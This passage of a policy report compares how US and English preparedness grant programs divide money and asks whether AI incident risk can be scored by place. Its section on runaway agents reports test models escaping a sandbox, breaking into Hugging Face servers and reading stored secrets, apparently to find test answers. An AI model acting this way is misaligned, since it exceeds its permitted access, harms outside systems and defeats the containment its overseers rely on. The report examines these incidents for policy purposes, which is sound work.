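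DHS argued that the dispute was about contracts and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims instead. It also argued that the states had no right to rely on the amounts in a funding notice. It defended the new awards as the product of a revised method that put more emphasis on transnational criminal organizations and illegal border crossings.

That last argument fits the awards poorly. California borders Mexico but lost a third of its money, while Missouri and North Carolina, which have no international land border, made large gains. A change in weights could have moved some money between states, but it seems unlikely to have given Wyoming more than New York.

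McElroy ruled for the states on December 22. She relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn federal decisions that are arbitrary or go beyond what Congress has authorized. Congress had told FEMA to consider risk and the likely effectiveness of each grant, but had not listed cooperation with immigration enforcement as a factor.

The judge also had direct evidence in a FEMA memo, which recommended that sanctuary jurisdictions receive only the minimum required by law and that the rest go to places that cooperated on immigration (Courthouse News, *DHS unlawfully favored certain states in counterterrorism grant awards*, 2025). The memo did not define a sanctuary jurisdiction. DHS had also given more weight to transnational organized crime and less to population density, without explaining how these changes produced the awards. Some items in the disfavored states' grants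 had fallen from millions of dollars to one dollar.

The amounts were also evidence. *Decision in State of Illinois v. Noem (2025)*, a post on an emergency managers' forum, quotes McElroy's opinion as referring to cuts of "conspicuous round-numbered amounts". In some cases officials had removed the millions digit, which would turn an award of $3,400,000 into $400,000. A formula that multiplies dozens of indicators would be very unlikely to produce such results. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Wins Lawsuit to Protect Critical Homeland Security Funding* (2025) quotes the judge's conclusion that "no plausible, rational formula could produce this result".

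McElroy ordered DHS to pay the plaintiffs the amounts in the August notice rather than send the awards back for recalculation, which would have depended too heavily on the department's good faith. Axios' *Trump-appointed judge* reports that a DHS official called the ruling "judicial sabotage" in a statement. The government appealed on February 20, 2026, then asked to withdraw its appeal, and the appeals court dismissed it on May 7.

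The case shows that officials can override a risk model whenever they control the final step. For three months after the awards, nobody could be sure that the cuts would be reversed. But the court could measure the awards against the published amounts, which also provided a ready remedy. If DHS had announced only the final figures, the states would have had to prove what a fair award should have been.

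This protection works best against crude interference. The law lets FEMA add other risk factors if it specifies them in writing. An administration that wanted to favor certain states could change the weights early, give a security reason and publish allocations that already reflected the change. A 5% shift would be much harder to detect than New York's 79% loss, especially since GAO found in 2018 that FEMA kept no proper record of why it changed its weights.

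The remedy was also limited to the allocations DHS had published in August. Those allocations had already cut New York's funding by more than $87 million compared with 2024, and the ruling did not restore that money. McElroy could enforce the published figures without deciding whether they matched the country's actual risks.

### What the guaranteed minimum protected

Connecticut, Delaware, Rhode Island and Vermont were on a list of sanctuary jurisdictions that DHS published in May 2025, and all four joined the lawsuit. Yet none of them lost any SHSP money in September. Each had been due the legal minimum of $4,362,750 and was awarded it. Illinois had been due $10.4 million under SHSP because of its risk, and DHS cut that to the same minimum. The officials who wrote the memo evidently believed they could override a score but could not go below a minimum set by Congress.

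This is a better argument for guaranteed minimums than most that their supporters made in 2005. A minimum protects a state from officials who dislike its policies. The state can enforce it without knowing anything about the risk model, because a court can calculate the minimum from the appropriation and the percentage in the law.

However, the amount protected is small. The minimum was about 10% of what Illinois had expected from SHSP and UASI, and about 3% of what New York had. UASI has no minimum for any city, so the District of Columbia kept all its SHSP money but lost more than four-fifths of its UASI money. In 2026, about three-quarters of the money budgeted for the two programs has no such protection, including most of the money for the places with the highest scores.

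Congress could extend the protection by fixing larger shares, but the fund would then respond less to risk. Fixing a state's share also doesn't guarantee when the state can spend the money or on what terms. In September 2025, DHS cut the time to complete projects from three years to one in every state, including those at the minimum. States that had planned three years of work would have had to finish it in one, while also spending money left over from earlier grants. McElroy overturned that change as well.

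Population formulas have a different weakness, which is that officials can interfere with the population figures, as DHS did with the Emergency Management Performance Grant. After a minimum for each state, the law divides this grant by population alone, without regard to risk. DHS issued the awards, then froze the money until each state certified its population as of September 30, excluding people the government had deported. States did not have the deportation data they needed, and federal law requires agencies to use census figures. McElroy struck down the certification requirement too.

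### Election conditions on the 2026 grants

For 2026, DHS published larger amounts for New York, including $59.2 million under SHSP, up from $38.2 million in the August 2025 notice. But the 2026 notice also attached new conditions to every state's award. FEMA withholds 20% of each recipient's total award until DHS confirms that the recipient has met election requirements.

Many of the conditions have little to do with protecting polling places or voting machines from attack. States must check the citizenship of everyone in their voter registration databases within 120 days of accepting the grant. They must also check poll workers' citizenship and show that they audit 5% of ballots by hand. Places whose voting machines count votes from barcodes or QR codes must submit a plan to replace those machines with hand-marked paper ballots.

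Recipients must separately spend at least 3% of their SHSP and UASI money on election security and 10% on border crises and immigration enforcement. Meeting the 3% requirement does not release the withheld 20%.

Kansas, for example, receives the guaranteed minimum SHSP award of $4,362,750. FEMA would hold back $872,550 of it, and Kansas would also have to spend about $436,000 on border and immigration work, regardless of its own assessment of its needs. The law still guarantees the size of the award, but the state cannot use all of it without meeting conditions unrelated to its risk score. Across all recipients, FEMA would withhold about $213 million, nearly as much as DHS tried to move between states in 2025.

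In July 2026, more than 24 states sued over the election and immigration conditions (FireRescue1, *Over 24 states sue Trump administration over conditions on disaster funding, grants*, 2026). Local governments in Tennessee, Texas and Ohio, including Nashville and Columbus, sued separately in Washington, D.C., where Judge Amir Ali ruled for them on September 28. He found that the agency had no authority to demand "unfunded reforms" in return for grant money (Knutson, *Judge strikes down Trump's bid to cut states' anti-terror funds*, 2026).

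In a passage that the writer Amee Vanderpool quotes, Ali found that Congress had not authorized the program for the election changes, because their purpose was not to prepare for or respond to "acts of terrorism". He therefore did not need to decide whether the changes would improve elections. Like McElroy, he compared what DHS had done with the purpose written into the law. A vaguer law, allowing grants for "public safety" in general, would have made both cases harder to win.

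The ruling came weeks before the midterm elections. Walter Olson welcomed it in *Another election meddling scheme blocked, for now* (2026) but described it as limited. The ruling concerned the election conditions, while the states' own lawsuit also challenges the immigration requirements attached to billions of dollars in FEMA and homeland security grants.

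## Allocation rules in cyber, public health, disaster and counter-drone programs

Four other American programs and one in England divide preparedness money differently from SHSP and UASI, and each has run long enough to show at least some of its weaknesses.

### The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program

Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program (SLCGP) in November 2021 and authorized $1 billion for it over four years. It is the closest precedent for an AI incident fund because it protects the computer systems of state and local governments, which AI agents can also break into. FEMA handles the money, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), another part of DHS, reviews the states' plans and projects.

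In its table of grant programs, the Congressional Research Service lists SLCGP's awards as the result of a DHS risk assessment and a competition. The statute prescribes a formula instead, and the formula contains no estimate of risk. According to GAO's *DHS Implemented a Grant Program to Enable State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial* (2025), every state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico must get at least 1% of the year's money, and four smaller territories get 0.25% each. These minimums take 53% of the fund, and tribal governments get about 3% through a separate program. The law divides the rest among the states, half by total population and half by rural population. A state's share is therefore roughly:

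share = 1% + 0.22 × (share of national population) + 0.22 × (share of national rural population)

Suppose one state has 0.2% of the population and 0.5% of the rural population, while another has 12% of the population and 5% of the rural population. The small state gets 1.15% of the money and the large one gets 4.74%, so the small state gets nearly 15 times as much per resident. Under the SHSP formula that critics attacked in 2005, a state with the smaller population got about six and a half times as much per resident as one with the larger population.

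For fiscal year 2023, the National Law Review gives the minimum as $4,082,282 for a state and $1,020,570 for a small territory. The 56 minimums totaled $216.4 million, 58% of the $374.9 million announced that year in CISA's *State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program*.

Rural population is a crude measure of vulnerability, but using it makes some sense because small towns often have no computer security staff. The formula does not account for threat or consequence, so a state whose hospitals and water systems are repeatedly attacked gets no more than a rarely attacked state with the same population. States must pass at least 80% of the money to local governments. Congress also counted rural areas twice, by using rural population to help set the size of each award and then requiring states to direct at least 25% of the money to rural areas.

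Risk matters more once the money reaches a state. U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires each state to write a cybersecurity plan that includes continuous vulnerability assessments "prioritized by degree of risk" and names the metrics for measuring progress in reducing risk. A planning committee approves the plan, and at least half of its members must have professional experience in cybersecurity or information technology. States can also apply jointly. PolicyRisk's *Title 6 Domestic Security* lists the 2025 federal share of costs as 60% for a single state and 70% for a group. The higher share gave states a modest reason to build one shared team instead of several small ones.

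#### What the auditors checked

DHS announced the program in September 2022. By August 1, 2024, it had approved about $172 million for 839 projects in 33 states and territories, although Congress had authorized $600 million for the first two years. States could apply before they had worked out the details of their projects, and DHS held their money until they had.

According to GAO, 284 of the 839 projects, worth $42 million, were for preventive work such as risk assessments and new equipment. Monitoring received $22 million, incident response $1 million and recovery $265,000. Another $75 million went to projects with several purposes, which may have included some response work. Only 11 projects were for response or recovery alone.

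GAO found that DHS's reviews met the law's requirements. It also examined 14 applications from seven states and territories and found that all seven recipients had met the eligibility rules, with some permitted exceptions. These checks of the process did not test whether attacks on local governments had become less frequent or less damaging.

#### Tennessee's 19.2%

The best-known figure for SLCGP's results comes from Tennessee, a grant recipient. The state's chief information officer told a House subcommittee in May that cybersecurity "maturity" had risen by 19.2% among local organizations that took part in the state's program for three years (Darby, 2026). Tennessee had received about $21 million over four grant cycles and used it to protect 89,684 computers and other devices and to train 21,236 local employees.

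The 19.2% comes from the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, a questionnaire that scores organizations from 1 to 7. Tennessee's slides show the average score for detecting attacks rising from 2.98 in 2023 to 4.05 in 2025. A score of 3 means that an organization has a documented policy, and a 4 means that it has partially documented standards or procedures. A 5 means that it is putting them into practice or has formally accepted the risk instead. Much of the improvement could therefore be better documentation, which has some value but does not show that intruders got in less often.

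The figure also covers only the 208 organizations that completed the questionnaire in all three years, out of more than 1,500 that the state contacted. Those 208 were probably more interested in security than the rest. Completing the questionnaire also made an organization eligible for grant money, which may have attracted those already planning improvements. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the 208 organizations would have improved anyway, for example because their insurers or software suppliers demanded it.

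The overall figure may understate the improvement, because the questionnaire changed in 2025 and, according to Darby's slides, the new questions may have lowered some organizations' scores. The figure is smaller than the rise in any of the five areas that the slides track from 2023 (21.5% to 35.9%), and the slides do not explain why. A more useful test would compare breaches and days of lost service in towns that received protection early with those in similar towns still waiting for it.

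#### The lapse and the campaign to restore the program

At the same hearing, Representative Andy Ogles said Congress owed it to taxpayers to ask "whether the outcomes match the investment", according to White in *US states urge Congress to renew cybersecurity grants*. Ogles nevertheless spoke in favor of the PILLAR Act, a bill to renew the program through 2033. The House advanced the bill in 2025, but it stalled in the Senate.

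Congress had still not renewed SLCGP by September 1, 2026, according to Quinlan (2026) in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities*. The association of state chief information officers (NASCIO) had just named renewal one of its three priorities for Congress. In June, a wider coalition of state and local associations had asked the Senate for $300 million for one year.

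Sources disagree on when the program ends. Quinlan writes that it expired in September 2025, PolicyRisk gives September 30, 2026, and New York's witness was still calling the expiry "imminent" in May. Most likely, the four years of funding ran out on the first date and the legal authority on the second. Recipients have four years to spend each award, so some projects can continue.

The lapse matters most for services that towns pay for by subscription. A firewall keeps working for a while after a grant ends, but software that monitors a town's computers for intruders stops when the town can no longer pay for it. Some state officials told GAO that they planned to use other federal grants or their own money to keep projects going, but Darby said that many local governments in Tennessee could not.

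### Public health emergency grants

The Public Health Emergency Preparedness program uses a simpler version of the same rule. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) pays each state health department a base amount and divides most of the rest by population. A few large cities receive their own awards.

In 2002, when Congress greatly expanded these grants after the anthrax attacks, the base was $5 million per state. That was about $10 for each resident of Wyoming and 14 cents for each resident of California. The 50 base payments came to $250 million, or 27% of the $918 million CDC had available. That is a much smaller share than SLCGP's minimums take, so large states gained more from the part distributed by population.

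This approach suits a danger that could appear anywhere. A new respiratory virus will reach every state, so each needs a laboratory, people who can trace an outbreak, and a plan for distributing medicine. Population is a reasonable first estimate of how many people will fall ill. CDC makes some allowance for concentrated risk through the Cities Readiness Initiative, which uses part of the money to prepare 72 metropolitan areas to hand out medicine quickly after an attack.

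The formula works less well when a new threat affects some places more than others. In 2016 the mosquito-borne Zika virus threatened mainly Puerto Rico and the Gulf Coast. Congress had not yet approved emergency money, so CDC paid for the response by taking about $44 million from health departments' preparedness grants nationwide. A department in a cold northern state lost money for its own staff because the program had no reserve.

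There is little evidence of results here too. In 2020 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed research on public health emergency practices at CDC's request and found the evidence sparse and uneven after almost two decades of federal spending. The COVID-19 pandemic then tested every state at once, but states differed so much in age, income and policy that researchers can say little from their death rates about what the grants had achieved.

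The program has lasted longer than SLCGP, although its budget has never been secure. Annual funding had fallen to $675 million by 2020 and was $735 million in fiscal year 2024. The Trump administration proposed ending the grants in its 2026 budget.

### Counter-drone grants

Neither formula can direct more money to places where a threat is greater. In 2025 Congress wanted to protect the 2026 World Cup from drones and had less than a year to do it.

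A law of July 4, 2025 provided $500 million over two years for equipment and training to detect, track and, in some cases, disable drones. Congress attached the money to SHSP's existing legal authority, so DHS did not have to set up a new grant system. FEMA invited applications on October 28 and accepted them by email because a government shutdown had frozen its online system. It announced the awards on December 30. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes FEMA's acting head as calling this the agency's fastest grant program outside disaster relief, with awards 25 days after the deadline. SLCGP took ten months just to get from its founding law to an announcement.

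#### How the first $250 million was divided

*Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems Grant Program Notice of Funding Opportunity* (Arnold, 2025) limited the first round to 12 recipients: 11 states hosting World Cup events, directly or indirectly, and the District of Columbia on behalf of the capital region, which was also preparing for the country's 250th anniversary. Each recipient got at least $3.325 million, and these minimums used up 16% of the money. FEMA divided the other $210.1 million equally between two risk tiers based on the events' security ratings. Recipients then competed within their tier on how effective their projects were likely to be.

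| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 5 | 7 |
| Money open to competition | $105.05 million | $105.05 million |
| Average competitive award | $21.0 million | $15.0 million |
| Highest total award | Texas, $30.3 million | California, $34.6 million |
| Lowest total award | New York, $17.7 million | Kansas, $5.3 million |

The tiers gave the higher-risk places an advantage of about 40% on average, but the competition could easily outweigh it. California, in Tier 2, received more than any Tier 1 recipient, and New York, in Tier 1, received less than four of the seven Tier 2 recipients. The award figures come from Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, which lists California, Georgia and Kansas under Tier 1. FEMA's bulletin places them in Tier 2, and the awards add up exactly to the two tiers' budgets only with that placement.

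With so few tiers, FEMA only had to decide which group each event belonged in. This avoided false precision, such as a claim that Dallas faced 8% more danger than Miami. The task was also unusually easy because officials knew the stadiums and dates in advance. It is harder to determine whether the equipment made anyone safer. DHS's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Grant Program* (2025) requires recipients to report the hours each system was in use, the number of drones it detected and the number of criminal investigations that followed. It also sets targets of 80% of the money for equipment and services and 20% for training.

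Such figures can be high when danger is low. A detector near a popular park might record hundreds of hobbyists' drones, while one at a quiet power station might record a single drone that was about to cause a blackout. A more useful requirement lets FEMA take back equipment unless recipients show that they are using it regularly. This would have discouraged purchases like the decontamination unit that Washington state bought without a team to use it.

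#### The second round

The other $250 million is for all 56 states and territories in fiscal year 2027. Newsroom America's *Mullin Joins White House Task Force at Drone Security Forum* (2026) says the money is meant to build lasting detection and response capabilities nationwide. The program has therefore moved from concentrating money on known events to spreading it across the country, even though another large event, the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics, is approaching.

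How widely the money spreads will depend on a detail. DHS promises the same minimums as SHSP, 0.35% or 0.08% of "total funds appropriated", but that total could have several meanings:

| Total used to calculate the minimum | Minimum per state | Part of the second round taken by minimums |
|---|---|---|
| This round's $250 million | $875,000 | 19% |
| Both rounds' $500 million | $1.75 million | 37% |
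| $950 million, the total implied by the first round's minimum | $3.325 million | 70% |

DHS could still send most of the money to places where drones pose the greatest danger under the first reading, but would have only about $74 million left to do so under the last. In its 2025 notice, DHS left the other details of the second round for later.

### Competition for disaster mitigation money

The counter-drone program held a competition among 12 governments, each of which was guaranteed some funding. FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) program, which paid for mitigation projects such as larger storm drains and stronger power lines, relied much more heavily on competition.

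BRIC had $500 million in its first round, for fiscal year 2020. FEMA set aside up to $600,000 for each of the 56 states and territories, a total of $33.6 million, and $20 million for tribes. It put the other $446.4 million, or 89%, into a national competition. A state's set-aside could pay for planning and perhaps a small project, but the state had to compete nationally to fund anything larger.

A competition can show whether a place has a good use for the money, which no risk score measures. But applicants had to submit engineering plans and the cost-benefit analysis FEMA required, and in most cases pay a quarter of the cost. A large city has engineers and grant writers to prepare an application, but a town with a part-time clerk may never submit an equally good project.

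FEMA's scoring added to the problem by awarding points for features such as up-to-date statewide building codes, which towns do not control. Headwaters Economics, a research group, found that the early awards favored coastal states and places with more staff and planning capacity. In 2021 GAO reported that officials in 10 of the 12 jurisdictions it interviewed found the application process for FEMA's mitigation grants complex and lengthy.

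The winning projects may still have been good. Coastal states face hurricanes and have expensive property to protect, so a perfect allocation might also have favored them. But the results depended on both the value of a project and how skillfully applicants described it, as DHS's effectiveness scores did in 2006. FEMA tried to separate the two by giving some communities free technical help with developing projects, though it could help only a small number.

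In April 2025 FEMA announced that it was ending BRIC, which it called wasteful, and canceled the pending applications from fiscal years 2020 to 2023. Some towns had already spent years on designs. Twenty states sued in July. In August, Judge Richard Stearns of the federal court in Boston stopped FEMA from spending the money on other purposes, and in December he ruled that the agency had ended the program unlawfully.

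The cancellation showed that applicants face more risk in competitive programs. Unlike a state with a guaranteed minimum, a town whose BRIC application was still under review had no award to enforce. Even after the states won their case, the town could only hope that FEMA would consider its project again.

### England's payments for flood protection

England's flood-defence program comes closest to paying for marginal risk reduction. From 2011 the government set a price for each kind of benefit and offered each project funding equal to the total value of its benefits at those prices. The government could pay for the whole project if that total covered the cost. Otherwise, the local council had to raise the rest from businesses, residents or its own budget, or make the project cheaper.

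Under the original prices, a project earned about 5.6 pence for each £1 of general economic benefit. For protecting homes, it earned 20 pence per £1 of damage avoided in better-off areas and 45 pence in the poorest fifth of areas. To set these prices, ministers had to decide openly how much more they would pay to protect poor households, whereas similar judgments are hidden in the weights of FEMA's risk score.

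The calculation depends on knowledge that most other programs lack. England has maps of flood risk, records of past floods and estimates of how much damage a given depth of water does to a house. But the prices applied to a project's total benefits, so a council could add an expensive section of wall to a very good scheme and still qualify, even if the last £1 million was not worth spending.

The reliance on outside contributions was another weakness. A scheme that qualified for government funding of 60% of its cost could go ahead only if someone else paid the other 40%. Finding that money was easier in a town with a large employer at risk of flooding than in a village with a few dozen houses. The requirement stretched the government's budget further, but it also made the order in which places were protected depend partly on who could pay.

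A sound rule for choosing projects does not prevent delays or cost overruns, and the program is also expected to protect fewer properties than the government promised. In 2023 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending in the United Kingdom, reported that the Environment Agency expected to protect 200,000 more properties by 2027, down from an original target of 336,000, partly because of inflation.

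The government announced simpler rules in October 2025, to take effect in April 2026. Under these rules, it pays the first £3 million of an approved project in full and 90% of any cost above that. A £10 million scheme would therefore receive £9.3 million and need £700,000 from other sources. Under the old rules, a scheme of the same size that qualified for £6 million would have needed £4 million from elsewhere. Value for money still affects which projects go ahead, but it no longer determines how much each one receives.

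The change should help places that could not raise contributions. But the budget will pay for fewer schemes unless the government adds money, so more now depends on how officials rank them. A council could use the old prices to work out what a scheme would earn, but under the new rules it has to wait for the ranking.

| Program | Rule | Main strength | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLCGP | 1% minimum per state, then half by total and half by rural population | Reaches small governments with no security staff | Ignores differences in threat, and Congress let it lapse |
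| Public health emergency grants | Base amount plus population | Maintains basic capacity in every state | No reserve for a new threat, so CDC cut all recipients to pay for Zika |
| Counter-drone grants, first round | Minimum, then competition within two risk tiers | Made awards within six months of the law | Measures activity instead of safety |
| BRIC | Small state set-asides, then national competition | Compares the costs and benefits of actual projects | Favored places with the staff to write strong applications |
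| England's flood defences, 2011 to 2026 | Payment according to expected benefit | Ties money to the damage a project should prevent | Left some places unprotected because they could not raise the rest of the cost |

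## Where AI risk lies and whether it can be scored by place

All the grant programs described so far divide money among places, or among projects in particular places. This makes sense for floods, because a river runs through some towns and not others. It makes some sense for terrorism, because attackers prefer certain targets. Some AI incidents also have a clear location. In others, the cause is in one country, the damage is in another, and the people best able to stop the incident work for a private company.

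The table compares four kinds of AI incident.

| Incident | Where it starts | Where the harm falls | Who could respond | Is a state or city a sensible unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattack on a local government or hospital | Anywhere in the world | The town, or the hospital's patients | Local computer staff, a state cyber center | Mostly |
| Failure of an AI system in public infrastructure | The supplier's software, or the way a city uses it | Wherever the system runs | The operator, the city, the supplier | Yes, unless many places share a supplier |
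| Misuse of AI to help make a biological weapon | Anyone with access to a capable model | Possibly the whole country | AI developers and national agencies, then health departments | Only for the medical response |
| AI agent acting against its operators' intentions | The computers of a developer or user | Any system the agent can reach | The developer, the owner of the affected system | Rarely |

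### Cyberattacks on towns and hospitals

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats" (Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). Online attackers can be anywhere, so a town's location has little effect on the threat it faces. How much an attacker could gain there matters more.

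Vulnerability and consequence differ from place to place. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Grant Program to Enhance State and Local Government AI Capacity* points out that ransomware attackers have used small weaknesses in old state and local systems to gain broad access. A town's systems are easier to break into when it has an outdated server and no security staff. Losing a hospital's computers does more harm where the next emergency room is 60 miles away.

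Scoring the risk to a city's network by city makes sense, because the city runs the network and can spend a grant on fixing it. State governments can help too. In August 2026 the Governor of California (2026) listed an expanded role for the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center among the steps California had taken against AI-enabled threats. Hospitals are harder to score by place, since many are private and treat patients from several counties.

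Shared systems also make risk harder to assign to one place. The Federation of American Scientists warns that as 911 centers move to interconnected, internet-based systems, an attack on one can spread more easily to others. A score built only from a county's own data would leave out that risk.

### Failures in public infrastructure

Because an AI system can fail without an attacker, threat here means the chance that the system fails. Vulnerability means the chance that the failure does damage, which is lower if trained staff can take over.

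The AI Incident Database includes several such cases. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists one in which a Waymo robotaxi reportedly obstructed an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, in March 2026. In the Chinese city of Zhuzhou, officials suspended a robotaxi service after one of its vehicles hit two pedestrians. The harm was local in both cases, and the response in Zhuzhou was also local.

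Local governments can do much less when they don't control the system. In February 2023, Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones reportedly underestimated a major earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. No Turkish city could have corrected Google's software, although cities could have kept sirens or other warning systems as a backup.

Scoring each city separately also misses the risk created by a common supplier. Suppose 50 cities use AI to control their water pumps, and each has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, about one city has a failure each year, and its neighbors can send crews. If all 50 use the same software and fail only when the supplier issues a faulty update, most years pass without a failure, but about once in 50 years every city fails together and no neighbor has crews to spare. Each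 city's risk score is the same in both cases, as is the average number of failures per year.

### Misuse of AI to make a biological weapon

Someone's chance of making a biological weapon with AI's help depends on their skill, the materials they can get and the information the model will provide. A town has almost no influence over any of these. If the disease spreads between people, it could cross state lines before doctors identify it, so the place of release would also have little effect on who eventually falls ill.

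AI developers can make their models refuse dangerous requests, but this safeguard is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the dual-use biology tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful uses) that testers gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and cyber tasks. Users can also remove any safeguards an open model has, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Danger may therefore come from a handful of companies at first and from anyone with suitable computers some months later.

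States and cities matter once people are ill. Existing public health grants combine a base amount with a share based on population, and the reasoning behind them applies whether or not AI helped cause the outbreak. A weapon that does not spread from person to person, such as anthrax, is an exception, because an attacker would have to choose a place to use it. Terrorism risk scores are already meant to account for that choice.

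### Agents acting against their operators' intentions

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that a runaway agent can cause harm far from its source. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had confined them to an isolated environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its test.

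The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials, inside OpenAI's systems. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. By November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) was citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

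The threat from such agents would be very hard to estimate for each city. A terrorist may favor famous buildings and a criminal may favor organizations that can pay, but the agents in the cases described earlier were looking for a photograph, some university figures and Australian health statistics. A city's chance of becoming a target may depend on whether it happens to hold a file useful for someone else's task.

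The source of AI risk is easier to locate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A few developers control the most capable models, so better monitoring inside those companies could protect many places at once. Giving San Francisco's city government a grant because OpenAI is headquartered there would not have the same effect.

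### What this does to a map of scores

To include biological misuse and runaway agents in a regional score, officials would have to decide where a national risk is located, and the scores would depend heavily on that decision. Suppose the expected annual losses from cyberattacks and infrastructure failures in the four regions of the earlier examples are $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million. Suppose also that biological misuse and runaway agents add an expected $100 million a year for the country as a whole.

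Officials could divide the national loss equally, because everyone is exposed to it. Or they could assign it all to the first region, because the AI developers are there. These are the shares of the fund that each region would get:

| Region | Local losses only | National loss divided equally | National loss assigned to the developers' region |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 32.5% | 70% |
| Second | 30% | 27.5% | 15% |
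| Third | 20% | 22.5% | 10% |
| Fourth | 10% | 17.5% | 5% |

The first region would receive $32.5 million of a $100 million fund under one method and $70 million under the other, although the estimated losses are identical. The methods differ in where they count the loss, so better data would not settle which one to use. Neither would do much to reduce the national loss, since regional governments don't run the developers' test environments. Scores by place are useful for local losses, but national losses need a separate decision.

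### What incident databases count

Even a score limited to local losses would need data on how often AI incidents happen in each place. Of the two best-known public collections, one is about 11 times as large as the other. The AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1,618 by the end of July 2026, and the OECD's monitor listed about 17,991 incidents and hazards in late September.

Part of the gap comes from what the two databases count. The OECD's monitor draws on many news articles and includes hazards, some of them far from causing any actual harm. One OECD (2025) entry, dated September 2026, describes a study in which agents developed their own shorthand in simulated environments. The AI Incident Database is smaller because people submit and research its entries, though it also relies mainly on media reports.

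Most entries in the AI Incident Database would not concern a preparedness fund. Of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026, 27 were scams and impersonations and 25 were political influence operations. Only 29 fell into the two groups closest to the incidents discussed here, physical systems such as robotaxis (18) and agents or cybersecurity (11). The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the same database, places only 2% of incidents before an AI system's release. The Hugging Face breach happened at that stage, when outsiders have the least chance of noticing a problem.

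The entries are also a poor guide to where incidents occur. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concerned Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton, who compiled them, explains that AI-generated media around an election there prompted a search for earlier local cases, and warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. In the previous three months, Atherton had searched news sources across southeastern Europe for incidents that the database had missed. A fund that scored places by their number of entries would have sent money to the places Atherton had searched.

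Recording a location does not always help. The OECD's monitor lists a Bollywood actress's lawsuit against a Los Angeles company under the United States, where the company is. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) likewise gives only the United States as the location of the breaches at Hugging Face and Modal. A country-level location is too broad for dividing money among states, and it doesn't show whether the incident began or did harm there.

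Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in Time. Globaia, which keeps its own selection of cases, cites Stanford University's AI Index for a total of 362 in 2025, compared with fewer than 100 a year until 2022. Many more people were using AI by then, so a real increase is likely. But journalists were also paying more attention, and the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Counts for past years also keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) points out. For instance, the failure of the Turkish earthquake alert entered the database more than three years after it happened.

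Attention affects these numbers at two points:

reports = incidents × share that someone notices × share that someone publishes

Suppose two cities each have 20 AI incidents, and newspapers report every incident that someone notices. The first city has a monitoring team that notices half of its incidents, while the second has no team and notices a tenth. The first would have ten reports and the second two, so a score based on reports would make the second look safer and give the first five times as much money, even though the second needs monitoring more. If the first city spent the money on more monitoring, its report count would rise, and so would its next award.

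### What the law makes companies report

Mandatory reporting could reduce the dependence on journalists. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report incidents, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. According to KQED, the duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. Mission Local reports that it also covers dangerously deceptive behavior by a model outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach caused no physical injury and began during an evaluation. An official from the emergency office told a legislative hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

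That result follows from choices lawmakers made in 2025. Amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, so near misses in those categories can go unreported. The law also applied to few models at first. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that most fell below the law's threshold for computing power, including the latest from the Chinese company DeepSeek, even though US government tests had found those far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

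Companies submit their reports to the state confidentially. They also send summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months by default, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The public should get its first overview from Cal OES's report to the legislature, due on January 1, 2027. The official register, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists no earlier report.

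Even complete reporting would not produce a map of where harm occurred. The text of the law, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires an incident report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not require the location of the harm. Sorting the reports by sender instead would mostly produce a list of company headquarters.

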